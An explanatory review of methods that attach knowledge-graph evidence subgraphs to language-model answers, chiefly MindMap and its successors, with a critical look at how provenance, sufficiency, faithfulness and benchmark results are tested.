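# Evidence subgraphs as justifications for language-model answers: MindMap, its successors and the tests of whether the evidence holds

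## What an evidence subgraph is and four questions to ask of it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer factual questions fluently whether or not the facts are right. An evidence subgraph is a small set of facts, usually from a structured database, that accompanies an answer as its justification and gives the reader something to check. *MindMap* (Wen, Wang and Sun, 2023) introduced a prompting method that produces such a subgraph and tested the method on medical questions. Researchers have built other systems that do this, and have also tested whether such evidence deserves readers' trust.

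### Facts as a graph

The database is a knowledge graph, a collection of facts in which named relations join entities such as people, places and films. Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project, is a large public one. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example (Inception, director, Christopher Nolan). If *E* is the set of entities and *R* the set of relations, the graph's triples form a subset of *E* × *R* × *E*. A subgraph is any selection of those triples, together with the entities and relations that occur in them.

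*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that pairs each question with five versions of its graph, gives the example "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?" Two triples answer it.

- (Paris, capital of, France)
- (France, currency, euro)

Each triple is one hop. Together they form a reasoning path from Paris, the entity in the question, through France to the euro. The question doesn't mention France, so neither triple is enough to answer it alone.

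Test questions of this kind usually come with a reference query, a short program in a database language such as SPARQL that retrieves the correct answer from the graph. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) defines the answer path as the triples that this query passes through. For the Paris question, the answer path is the two triples above. A real graph also holds thousands of other facts about Paris and France, most of them not needed to answer the question.

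### From graph to prompt

A model may not need the graph. The fact that France uses the euro probably appeared many times in its training data, so the model can recall it from its weights, as parametric knowledge. Retrieval-augmented generation adds a second source. Before the model answers, a program searches documents or a graph for relevant material and adds it to the prompt. With a graph, the program typically finds "Paris" in the question, matches it to an entity, collects triples around that entity and writes them out as text.

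The commonest way of writing them is a plain list of edges, like the two lines above. Another groups the facts by subject in JSON, a general data format:

`{"Paris": {"capital of": "France"}, "France": {"currency": "euro"}}`

Markowitz and colleagues compared five formats for writing a graph as text. They tested seven models, most of them from 2024, on tasks such as finding a triple or counting an entity's relations. Grouped JSON had the highest average accuracy, 0.42, and the list of edges was close behind. JSON-LD, a web standard full of long identifiers, averaged 0.34. It also took about 13,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to represent a graph, compared with about 2,600 for the list of edges.

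The prompt must also ask for the evidence. Canedo used an instruction, common in research and in products, that tells the model to answer using only the provided facts and then list each fact it used as subject, relation and object. The reply to the Paris question would be "euro", followed by the two triples. The justification is only the triples that the model cites, a much smaller graph than the one the program supplied, which held 50 triples in Canedo's experiments.

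### Four ways for the evidence to fail

A reader who sees the answer "euro" with two triples under it can still be misled in four ways, and an answer can have any one of these problems without the other three.

**Provenance** is whether each cited triple is in its supposed source. Suppose the supplied graph contains (Paris, capital of, France) but nothing about French money. The model recalls the missing fact, writes (France, currency, euro) as if it had come from the graph, and takes its answer from that line. The two triples establish the answer and are easy to read. The answer also depends on them, since changing "euro" to "French franc" in the written line would change the answer to "French franc". But one of the two cited triples is not in the graph. A program can catch this by looking up every triple, and Canedo scores provenance as the fraction of cited triples that match the supplied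 subgraph.

Papers use different names for these properties. Canedo calls that fraction "evidence faithfulness". Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, use "provenance" differently, to mean whether a claim came from the retrieved text or from the model's memory.

**Sufficiency** is whether the cited triples together establish the answer. Suppose a model answers "euro" and cites (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, member of, European Union). Both triples are in the graph, and the membership triple led the model to its answer. The evidence is still insufficient, though many readers would accept it, because Sweden is also an EU member and uses the krona.

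*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if a plausible answer exists given the information in the text. Unlike entailment, which concerns whether a particular answer follows, this definition doesn't require an answer beforehand. An evidence subgraph comes with an answer, so judging it is closer to testing entailment, but the paper's examples still apply. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali takes the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A triple whose subject is labelled only "Paris" is ambiguous in the same way.

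Language models often answer correctly even when the evidence is insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 did so in 35 to 62% of cases with insufficient context. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) reports a more direct count. Among correct answers with a verbatim citation, the citation established the answer in 90% of cases for Google's Gemini, 74% for Mistral and Gemma 4, and only 48% for Llama.

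A test of sufficiency should cover only the facts shown to the reader, because a large graph may well contain necessary facts that the reader never sees. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) audited 21 findings from a graph of financial data and found two whose accompanying evidence left out trading volumes that the findings depended on.

**Faithfulness** is whether the model's answer depended on the evidence it cites. For the Paris question, the model answers "euro" and cites both triples, which are in the graph, establish the answer and are easy to read. Yet the model may have produced "euro" from memory and then picked the triples because they agreed, and a reader can't tell from the output whether this happened. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this pattern post-rationalization.

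Changing the supplied graph can show whether a model uses it. Suppose "euro" is replaced with "French franc" and the question is asked again. If the model now answers "French franc", it was using the graph, and if it repeats "euro", it was not. Abbas and colleagues applied this test to text passages on six open models, mostly by changing dates. They discarded cases in which a model gave neither value or both. Among the rest, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model, and in the four largest models at least 89% of those remembered claims still carried a citation. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, separated remembered claims from the others no better than chance, so checking for support cannot replace checking for faithfulness.

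The size of the change affects the result. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3% did when it was more than a century away. Similarly, a model might use the graph's value when it gives the franc as the currency of France but not when it gives the rupee, so a substitution test measures reliance on the evidence at a given level of believability. Deleting the currency triple would be a weaker test, because a model that had been using the graph could give the same answer from memory.

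**Plausibility** is whether a person finds the evidence readable and relevant. Two of the seven text formats in Canedo's experiments show relations only as Wikidata codes, such as P17 for "country". Suppose a model is given the two Paris triples in such a format, answers "euro" because of them, and shows the user the same codes as evidence. The triples are in the source, they are enough to support the answer, and the model used them, but few people could understand them.

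Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They argue that human judges can measure only plausibility, because a person who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Dependence on the cited evidence is a narrower and more testable version of faithfulness.

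Better user decisions also don't show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust outputs with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is.

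### Right answers on bad evidence, and wrong answers on good

Each of the four properties is distinct from the answer being right. A model could answer "euro" and cite (Paris, capital of, Germany) and (Germany, currency, euro). The first triple is false, but the path is connected and ends at the correct answer, so a checker that looked only at the endpoint would accept it. Canedo reads a correct answer with fabricated triples as a sign that the model recalled the answer and made up the citations.

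Conversely, an answer can be wrong even when every cited triple is true. For example, a model might cite (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, former currency, French franc) and answer "French franc" to a question about the currency now in use. Both triples pass a lookup, but they are not sufficient evidence for the answer because the second gives a former currency.

An answer can pass on all four questions and still be wrong if its source is wrong. If an editor had entered the franc as France's current currency, a model could read that triple, cite it clearly and answer "the franc". Nasir and colleagues point out that a record of where a value came from does not establish that the value is true. Evaluations of these systems therefore need at least two scores, one for the answer and one for the evidence.

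### Rationales and graphs of a network's insides

A textual rationale gives the same support in prose: "Paris is the capital of France, and France uses the euro, so the answer is the euro." A chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, is a similar kind of support. Triples are easier for a program to check because each is a single claim in a fixed form that can be looked up. Prose can include what a bare triple leaves out, such as dates, exceptions and how one claim follows from others.

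Presenting an explanation as a graph does not by itself make it faithful, because a model can compose triples after it has answered as easily as sentences. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this problem in written explanations, which can be fluent and persuasive yet fail to reflect the computation that produced the output. Researchers cannot observe that computation directly, so they rely on proxy tests, whose results can differ across tasks and models.

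Research on the inner mechanisms of neural networks uses "subgraph" in a different sense. *ADAG* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's entire computation that leaves out the irrelevant parts. *WASD* (2026) credits the AI company Anthropic with circuit tracing, a method that draws an "attribution graph" for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are pieces of the input, internal features and possible outputs. An edge's weight is the activation of its source feature multiplied by that feature's influence on the target node, according to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026).

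For the Paris question, an edge in the evidence subgraph is a claim about the world, that France uses the euro, while an edge in an attribution graph is a claim about the network, that activity in one feature made "euro" a more likely output. The attribution graph provides no evidence that France uses the euro, but it bears directly on how the model reached its answer. That account is only approximate, because the method traces a simplified replacement of the model.

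### Scores and benchmarks

Knowledge-graph question answering is the task of answering questions with entities from a graph, and many questions have several correct answers. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the system found. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

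The countries that border Luxembourg are Belgium, France and Germany. If a system asked to name them answers France and Switzerland, its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.4. Its exact-match score is 0, because exact match requires the whole answer to agree with the reference.

Some studies compute F1 over words instead of entities. If the reference is "euro" and the model writes "euro currency", precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. F1 can also score programs that flag wrong answers. In that case, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the program flags.

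Two benchmarks dominate the field. *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) introduced WebQSP, which has 4,737 mostly simple questions with reference queries for Freebase, a knowledge graph that is no longer updated. *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018) added hops, conditions and comparisons to those queries to make the 34,689 harder questions of ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ).

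WebQSP and CWQ both contain many errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) inspected samples by hand in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* and judged only 52% of 100 WebQSP items and 49.3% of 300 CWQ items to be correct. In WebQSP, the listed answer to a question about who is president of Peru "now" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. The listed answer to another question, about what the Australian dollar is called, is "AUD", so exact-match scoring rejects "Australian dollar". A system can therefore lose points even when its answer and evidence are both sound, and a difference of a few points between two systems on these benchmarks is weak evidence that one of them answers better.

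## MindMap: prompting a model to answer with a graph of its evidence

MindMap wraps a graph search and a few prompts around an ordinary language model. Wen and colleagues posted it in August 2023 and published a revised version at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, a year later. It involves no training, so it works with commercial models that outsiders can use but not modify. A program collects small subgraphs from a medical knowledge graph, the model rewrites them as sentences, and a final prompt asks for an answer along with a "mind map" of the evidence. (An unrelated method by Yangyu Wu, Xu Han and colleagues, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, is also named MindMap and groups facts about the same subject into "evidence chains".)

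### Searching the graph

The first prompt shows the model two worked examples and asks it to list the medical entities in the patient's question. The patient's words often differ from the graph's labels, so a program turns each extracted name *m* and each graph entity *e* into vectors, *h*ₘ and *h*ₑ, using an older language model called BERT. It then links the name to the entity whose vector points in the most similar direction:

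link(*m*) = the entity *e* that maximizes (*h*ₘ · *h*ₑ) / (‖*h*ₘ‖ ‖*h*ₑ‖)

Some entity in the graph always has the highest similarity, and the paper describes no minimum. If a symptom is missing from the graph, MindMap would therefore still link it to some entity, and the search would return true facts about the wrong one.

Next, the program looks for paths between the linked entities. Suppose a patient reports fatigue, itching and a cough, and an invented graph holds six triples:

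- (fatigue, possible disease, hepatitis)
- (itching, possible disease, hepatitis)
- (hepatitis, needs test, blood test)
- (hepatitis, needs medication, antiviral drug)
- (cough, possible disease, pneumonia)
- (pneumonia, needs test, blood test)

Suppose also that the search can follow an edge in either direction and that the limit, *k*, is two hops.

1. The search starts at fatigue, with itching and cough as candidates. It reaches itching in two hops, through hepatitis.
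2. Itching leaves the list of candidates and becomes the new starting point. Two hops from itching lead to fatigue, the blood test and the antiviral drug, but not to cough.
3. The program stores the path fatigue–hepatitis–itching and restarts from cough, the only candidate left.
4. With no candidates remaining, the search ends with one stored path.

That path is a reason to suspect hepatitis, because hepatitis accounts for two of the three symptoms. With *k* = 4, the search would also connect itching to cough through hepatitis, the blood test and pneumonia. Every triple on this second path is in the graph, but together they show only that doctors use the same blood test for both diseases.

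A separate neighbour search adds the triples one hop from each linked entity. In this example, they connect fatigue and itching to hepatitis, and cough to pneumonia. If a neighbour seems related to the question, the search adds that neighbour's triples too. Hepatitis passes this check, so the evidence also includes the blood test and the antiviral drug, neither of which was on the stored path.

Searching a real graph returns far more than fits in a prompt. In the 2023 version, the program groups the subgraphs by their starting entity and keeps a random sample of any group that is too large. This keeps each symptom represented, but the sampling ignores relevance, so it can discard a triple needed for the answer.

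### Asking for the map

The program writes each remaining subgraph as a chain of names, and another prompt asks the model to turn the chains into numbered sentences, with labels such as "Path-based Evidence 1" and "Neighbor-based Evidence 1". Wen and colleagues intended this step to shorten the evidence and merge different names for the same thing. In their example, the model merges "vaginitis" with "atrophic vaginitis", although vaginitis can also be an infection and the atrophic kind comes from low oestrogen. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred MindMap's answer in that example because it named the specific condition, while a rival answer said only "vaginitis".

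The final prompt casts the model as an excellent doctor and gives it the patient's words. The numbered evidence follows, introduced by the words "Combine the knowledge you already have". The prompt then asks what disease the patient has, which tests would confirm it and which medications would treat it, and it tells the model to think step by step. The model must produce three things: a short answer, an "inference process" and a "decision tree", which is the mind map. For the invented patient, the inference process might look like this:

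`Path-based Evidence 1('fatigue'->'possible disease'->'hepatitis')->Neighbor-based Evidence 1('hepatitis'->'needs test'->'blood test')->result 1('hepatitis')`

The tree repeats these entities and relations as nodes, each labelled with the number of its evidence.

The numbers make provenance partly checkable because a program could look up whether Path-based Evidence 1 really links fatigue to hepatitis. But the numbered sentence is the model's paraphrase of a subgraph, so a full check would need the original triples. The prompt also invites the model to add steps from memory, but the format doesn't label them, so a reader cannot assume that everything in a MindMap tree came from the medical database. Some later systems tag retrieved and inferred steps separately. The 2023 version of the paper describes every entity in the mind map as grounded in the retrieved graph, while the published version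 says the entities come from both the graph and the model's own knowledge.

The paper's main example is a patient whose complaints include "jaundice in my eyes". Jaundice is a yellowing of the skin and eyes that often signals liver disease. Systems that searched documents matched the word "eye" and recommended drugs and tests unrelated to the liver. MindMap named cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, and recommended a blood test. Wen and colleagues present this as evidence that MindMap is robust to misleading retrieval. But they chose this single case, and GPT-3.5 could probably have linked jaundice to the liver without the graph. Altering the liver triples and asking again would have shown whether the answer depended on them.

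### Results on three medical datasets

Wen and colleagues ran MindMap on GPT-3.5 and compared it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without retrieval, and with three retrieval systems on GPT-3.5. Two of these systems searched documents written from the same knowledge graphs that MindMap used, one by keyword (BM25) and the other by embedding vectors. The third, plain graph retrieval, added the shortest paths between entities to the prompt.

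| Dataset | Test questions | Content | Triples in its graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenMedGPT-5k | 714 | English patient questions with answers written by GPT-3.5 | 5,802 |
| CMCQA | 468 | Chinese doctor–patient dialogues from 45 clinical departments | 506,490 |
| ExplainCPE | 400 | Five-way multiple-choice questions from China's pharmacist licensing exam | 506,490 |

On GenMedGPT-5k, GPT-4 ranked the answers of all six systems against the reference answer. MindMap's average rank was 1.87, ahead of embedding retrieval at 3.12, plain graph retrieval at 3.42, the GPT-4 baseline at 4.18 and GPT-3.5 at 4.86. GPT-4 also compared pairs of answers for factual correctness, and chose MindMap's over the GPT-4 baseline's on 76% of questions and over plain graph retrieval's on 74%.

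These figures make MindMap look better than it is. The reference answers and the English graph each draw on a disease database from a project called ChatDoctor, so any system with access to the graph had something close to an answer key. The comparison with the other retrieval systems is therefore fairer than the one with GPT-4 alone. The judge's preferences are also a concern, because over 714 questions it favored MindMap on "diversity and integrity" in 100% of comparisons with each of five systems. It may have been reacting to the length or layout of MindMap's answers.

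The advantage shrank on CMCQA, where MindMap and plain graph retrieval tied with an average rank of 2.3. For diagnosis, the judge preferred MindMap to GPT-4 in 28% of cases, preferred GPT-4 in 25% and called the rest ties. Wen and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to the Chinese graph, which lacks some of the facts needed for the dialogues.

ExplainCPE has fixed correct answers, so results on it don't depend on a judge. Wen and colleagues used the same Chinese graph for this test, which they chose because it fits the exam questions poorly.

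| System | Correct | Wrong | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72% | 27.7% | 0.2% |
| MindMap on GPT-3.5 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 0.5% |
| Embedding retrieval | 54.2% | 45.2% | 0.5% |
| MindMap without "Combine the knowledge you already have" | 53.5% | 46% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 52.2% | 47.2% | 0.5% |
| BM25 retrieval | 50% | 44.2% | 5.7% |
| Plain graph retrieval | 42% | 44% | 14% |

MindMap's lead of 9.5 points over GPT-3.5 alone is too large to attribute to chance on 400 questions. But when the prompt didn't tell the model to use its own knowledge, it got only about five more questions right than it did without a graph, which could easily be chance. So with a poorly fitting graph, the evidence helped only when the prompt also told the model to use its own knowledge. The paper doesn't include a run with the same step-by-step prompt and no graph, so some of the gain may come from the prompt.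 Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better still because it had seen the exam questions in training.

Wen and colleagues also tested the two searches separately on GenMedGPT-5k, using BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference. The score was 0.700 with only the path search, 0.707 with only the neighbour search and 0.796 with both. They conclude that the searches complement each other, and add that the path search struggles to find medications and tests. In the invented graph, too, only the neighbour search found these.

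But GPT-3.5 with no evidence scored 0.780, well above the versions that used only one search. It is unclear why half of the evidence should be so much worse than none. Nearly all of the loss was in precision, which extra material lowers, while recall barely changed. The one-search versions may just have produced wordier answers, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about the value of either search.

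### A hallucination score made of keywords

Wen and colleagues also report that MindMap reduces hallucination by their own measure. They trained a model to extract medical keywords, ran it on each answer and on the reference answer, and compared the two lists with tf-idf similarity, which gives more weight to rarer words. They take a higher score to mean less hallucination. MindMap scored 0.607, compared with 0.589 for embedding retrieval, 0.587 for plain graph retrieval and 0.556 for GPT-3.5 alone.

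The score measures shared vocabulary. Suppose the reference answer is cirrhosis, confirmed by a blood test. The answer "this isn't cirrhosis, and you don't need a blood test" could score well because it contains the right keywords. An answer that recommends a liver function panel for scarring of the liver means nearly the same as the reference, but could score poorly because it shares few words with it. Correct advice that the reference leaves out would also lower the score.

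The same MindMap system scores 0.607 in the paper's main comparison and 0.589 on the same dataset in the test of the two searches. The lower score is level with that of embedding retrieval, so this measure does not show that graph evidence reduces hallucination more than retrieved documents do.

### What the experiments left untested

None of these measurements covers the mind map itself. BERTScore and the GPT-4 comparisons assess answers and explanations, exam accuracy depends on the chosen option, and the hallucination score compares keywords with those in a reference answer. Wen and colleagues did not count how many of the maps' triples were in the knowledge graph, or check whether those triples established the answers. They also did not report a study with human readers.

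The paper's largest gap is that it doesn't directly test whether the mind map is faithful to the model's reasoning. The abstract describes the map as revealing the model's "reasoning pathways", but no experiment changes a fact in the graph to see whether the answer changes with it. Later researchers did supply wrong evidence on purpose, but to other systems. The closest result in the MindMap paper covers cases that GPT-3.5 alone got right and plain graph retrieval got wrong. MindMap got 55% of them right. Wen and colleagues count this as a success, since the model recovered many answers that retrieval would have spoiled. In the other 45%, however, the model lost a correct answer, presumably because of the retrieved material. The retrieved evidence therefore probably influences answers, for worse as well as for better, but this result doesn't establish that the triples in the map are the ones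 that had the influence.

Most of the limitations that Wen and colleagues list concern the graph. It may contain errors, biases or outdated facts, and the model may depend on it too heavily and do badly where the graph has gaps. Combining the model with the graph may also cause unexpected errors, especially with vague questions. They also warn that a complex or obscure mind map could leave users unable to follow how the system reached a conclusion. This warning is about plausibility, and they do not discuss whether a clear map could misrepresent how the model arrived at its answer.

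### Re-evaluations with later models

The original results are for models from 2023, but researchers still use MindMap as a comparison method, for example in *Ontology-Based Knowledge Graph Framework for Industrial Standard Documents* (2025). In *A Pilot Empirical Study on When and How to Use Knowledge Graphs* (2025), Yuan, Liu and colleagues re-implemented MindMap and five other methods and tested them on datasets that included the same three medical ones. On ExplainCPE, MindMap scored 56.9% using a small model, Qwen1.5-7B, and the original Chinese graph, while the same model without a graph scored 60.1%. MindMap also trailed the unaided model on CMCQA. On GenMedGPT-5k its BERTScore was slightly higher, at 63.6 against 63.0.

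MindMap's ExplainCPE accuracy rose to 70.7% when a "specialized" graph replaced the original. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that a complete graph matters. But they built their specialized graphs by having a language model extract triples from the test datasets, and the sample prompt they print includes the correct answer. The improvement may therefore come from answers that leaked into the graph.

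Yuan and colleagues also measured what happens when the prompt asks for a mind map. They used a pipeline of their own for this, with evidence in three forms, and the figures are accuracy on ExplainCPE:

| Evidence supplied | No special prompt | Mind-map prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Separate facts | 73.3% | 59.5% |
| Paths | 63.2% | 55.4% |
| Subgraphs | 66.7% | 56.2% |

Asking for a map lowered scores by 8 to 14 points, which left all three versions below the unaided model's 60.1%. A small model may struggle to answer an exam question and draw a tree at once, so the drop could be smaller for a stronger model. The result doesn't apply directly to the original method, since the full re-implementation of MindMap scored 70.7% on this dataset, but it suggests that asking for a justification can make the answer worse.

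MindMap did better in another re-evaluation. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognition Inspired RAG with Knowledge Graph for Complex Problem Solving*, ran it on LLaMA2-13B, an open model from 2023. Exact match on WebQSP was 53.1% with MindMap, 49.3% with graph facts simply added to the prompt and 47.9% with no graph. Yuan and colleagues, using the smaller LLaMA2-7B, had found that WebQSP scores were lower with MindMap (30.8%) than without it (43.3%). The two teams used different models and graphs, and either choice may affect the score more than the MindMap prompts do.

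Graph facts may also be less useful to stronger models. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested graph retrieval, though not MindMap itself, on four OpenAI models up to GPT-5.2. The tests used a public biomedical graph and MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-5.2 answered 92.7% correctly on its own, 91.3% with neighbouring triples in the prompt and 92.0% when another model wrote database queries to fetch the facts. No model's score changed by more than 3.4 points. The samples of 150 to 200 questions were too small to rule out a modest gain or loss, but a lead as large as MindMap's 9.5 points would probably have been visible.

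Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then built a graph of invented drugs and diseases, which could not have appeared in any model's training data. The models scored 21–23% without the graph, about what guessing among four options would give, and 99–100% with it. Both authors work for the company whose graph database they tested, but their reporting of the unfavourable MedQA result is evidence that they were not simply trying to sell it. They conclude that a graph helps only when it contains facts that the model can neither recall nor infer.

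The test on real drugs was less clean. The models averaged about 84% without any graph on 13 drugs approved in the United States in 2026, apparently because drug names often contain clues to what the drugs treat. The only drug they reliably missed treats a rare blood cancer, and its name contains no clue to that use.

This matters for justification as well as accuracy. Most of MindMap's test questions were about familiar medical facts. If a model can answer such a question correctly without the graph, a correct answer doesn't show that the attached triples produced it. When the facts are invented, the model can get the answer only from the graph, so a near-perfect score is good evidence that it used the graph.

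### A mind map of questions

Cheng and colleagues compared MindMap with their own system, CogGRAG, which uses the term "mind map" differently, to mean a tree of sub-questions. The tree is a plan for finding an answer and contains no evidence at first. One example asks when the manager who recruited David Beckham was in charge of Manchester United. The model splits the question into who recruited Beckham and when that person managed the club. Each node holds a sub-question, its depth and a marker for whether to split it further.

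Once the tree is complete, the model extracts the entities and partial triples it needs from all the sub-questions at once. A program fetches the surrounding facts from Wikidata and keeps triples whose cosine similarity to the extracted ones is above 0.7. The model then answers from the bottom of the tree up. A second model checks each answer, and if it rejects one, the first model tries again. The first model may also reply "I don't know".

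Planning before retrieval makes it possible to search for Alex Ferguson, who isn't named in the question. The check is limited because, according to the paper's formula, the second model receives the sub-question, the proposed answer and the earlier verified answers, but not the retrieved triples. It can detect an answer that conflicts with the earlier ones or with its own knowledge, but it cannot check whether the triples support the answer.

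With LLaMA2-13B, CogGRAG's exact match on CWQ was 53.4%, compared with 43.7% for MindMap and 28.8% for the model alone. With the stronger Qwen2.5-32B, it raised exact match from 50.3% to 62.7%, a gain about half as large. Cheng and colleagues also report a "hallucination" rate, which counts any wrong answer, of 25.0% for CogGRAG and 49.7% for MindMap on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Much of the difference comes from CogGRAG declining to answer 40.6% of the questions, compared with 22.4% for MindMap. The reported rates of correct answers, 34.4% for CogGRAG and 27.9% for MindMap, are identical to the systems' ROUGE-L scores in the main results. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, so these figures may not be counts of correct answers.

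### Graphs that the model builds itself

MindMap needs an existing graph, and many subjects don't have one. *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a graph for each question from memory and then correct it with web searches. One example question is which play was the basis for Leonard Bernstein's Symphonic Dances, which the pianist Dag Achatz transcribed.

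1. The model extracts entities and relations from the question: Achatz, Bernstein and the Symphonic Dances.
2. It expands the graph from memory for up to three rounds, adding (Symphonic Dances, is from, West Side Story).
3. In up to five retrieval steps, it picks a triple that looks doubtful or incomplete. A program searches Wikipedia and Google and returns the three most relevant paragraphs. The model uses them to add (West Side Story, inspired by, Romeo and Juliet).
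4. It answers "Romeo and Juliet" by following the path, under an instruction to use only triples in the finished graph.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 found them hard, Meta's Llama 4 Scout had an accuracy of 14.1% using only its memory and 37.1% with the searches. Ordinary text retrieval from Wikipedia reached 16.6%. On CWQ, the searches added less than one point.

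Wu and colleagues also report recall, the share of questions whose correct answer appears somewhere in the graph. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, the searches raised recall from 22.6% to 49.4%, yet accuracy fell from 25.3% to 23.5%, so the model often failed to use a correct answer that was in the graph. On HotpotQA, by contrast, GPT-4o answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, although the graph contained the right answer for only 53.9%. A lenient LLM judge may account for part of that gap. For the rest, the graph would not be the real basis for the answer, because the model drew on something else despite the instruction.

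It is also harder to tell where a triple came from than it is in MindMap. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a triple the model writes from memory may be a hallucination and that the error can spread as the graph grows. Triples from memory and from the web go into the same graph, and the paper doesn't describe any label that distinguishes them.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru kept such a record in a smaller experiment. Their system extracted 40 invented facts from documents, stored them in an initially empty graph and marked every new node as having come from a source. It answered all 80 test questions correctly. A model that read the relevant passage directly did too, but the graph system needed 40 calls to a language model instead of 80 because it answered repeat questions about the same entity by lookup. The documents were short and artificial. According to *Are Large Language Models Effective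 Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025), how well leading models extract graphs from real documents without a fixed list of relations remains "insufficiently answered".

In *From Chains to Graphs*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to write a graph of its reasoning before it answers. The model uses no outside sources. The nodes are steps in an argument, and an edge means one step depends on another. To compare the release dates of the first iPhone and the first Harry Potter film, for example, the model writes one branch for each date and joins them at the conclusion.

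To make training examples, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write several reasoning graphs for each of about 10,000 logic questions and merge each question's graphs into one. After training on these graphs, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 43.3% to 61.0%, close to GPT-4o's 61.5%. Comparing the model with its untrained version doesn't show how much of the gain came from the graph format and how much from training on GPT-4o's solutions. Accuracy rose by 38 points on one set of logic puzzles but by less than half a point on AR-LSAT, a set of law-school admission questions.

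Chen and colleagues describe their training graphs as logically consistent and factually grounded, but their filter kept any graph whose final answer was correct. A graph that reached the right answer through a false step would have passed, and the model would have learned from it.

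## Reasoning on Graphs: models trained to answer from paths in the graph

MindMap uses only prompts and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead trains an open model, LLaMA2-Chat-7B, to propose routes through a knowledge graph and to answer from the facts that a program finds along them. The evidence is a set of reasoning paths, which the model can also explain in prose.

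### Plan, retrieve, answer

The method starts from relation paths, which are sequences of relations with no entities in them. For the question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, a useful relation path is *capital of → currency*. The system then works in three steps.

1. The model reads the question and writes relation paths as plans. Beam search, which tracks several of the most probable outputs at once, supplies the top three.
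2. A program starts from each entity in the question and follows each plan through the graph. From Paris, it finds Paris → capital of → France → currency → euro. If a relation leads to several entities, the program keeps a path for each.
3. The model reads the question together with all the retrieved paths and writes the answer.

Because the plans contain no entities, they still work when facts change. If France replaced the euro, the same plan would retrieve the new currency. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what type of government "the country with Northern District" has. ChatGPT asked which country the user meant, while Reasoning on Graphs retrieved a path from Northern District through Israel to "parliamentary system" and answered correctly.

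A program fetches the paths, so every retrieved triple is in the graph. The explanation is less reliable because the model writes it freely and nothing checks it against the paths. ChatGPT also wrote the 2,000 examples of explanations used in training after seeing both the paths and the correct answers, so the model learned to justify a known answer rather than report how it reached one.

### Shortest paths as training targets

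Let *q* be the question, *a* the correct answer, *G* the graph and *z* a relation path. Training should raise the probability of the correct answer, which Luo and colleagues split into answering and planning:

P(a | q, G) = Σ P(a | q, z, G) × P(z | q), summed over all relation paths z

P(z | q) is the probability that the model proposes the plan *z*, and P(a | q, z, G) is the probability that it answers correctly from what the plan retrieves. Instead of maximizing this sum directly, Luo and colleagues maximize a lower bound on its logarithm:

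log P(a | q, G) ≥ E[log P(a | q, z, G)] − KL(Q(z) ‖ P(z | q))

Q is a target distribution over good plans, and E is the average over plans drawn from it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's plans are from the target and is zero when they match.

This requires a list of good plans for each training question. Luo and colleagues do not take the plans from the benchmarks' reference queries. They count a relation path as valid if it leads from an entity in the question to the correct answer somewhere in the graph, and they give all valid paths equal weight. There are too many valid paths to use, so they keep only the shortest. With *n* shortest relation paths, the planning loss is

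planning loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(z | q), summed over the n shortest relation paths

The full objective adds the log-probability of the correct answer, given a sample *Z* of those shortest paths, and training maximizes the total:

objective = log P(a | q, Z, G) + (1/n) × Σ log P(z | q)

The model is trained on about 216,000 examples of writing a relation path for a question and about 30,000 examples of answering a question from given paths.

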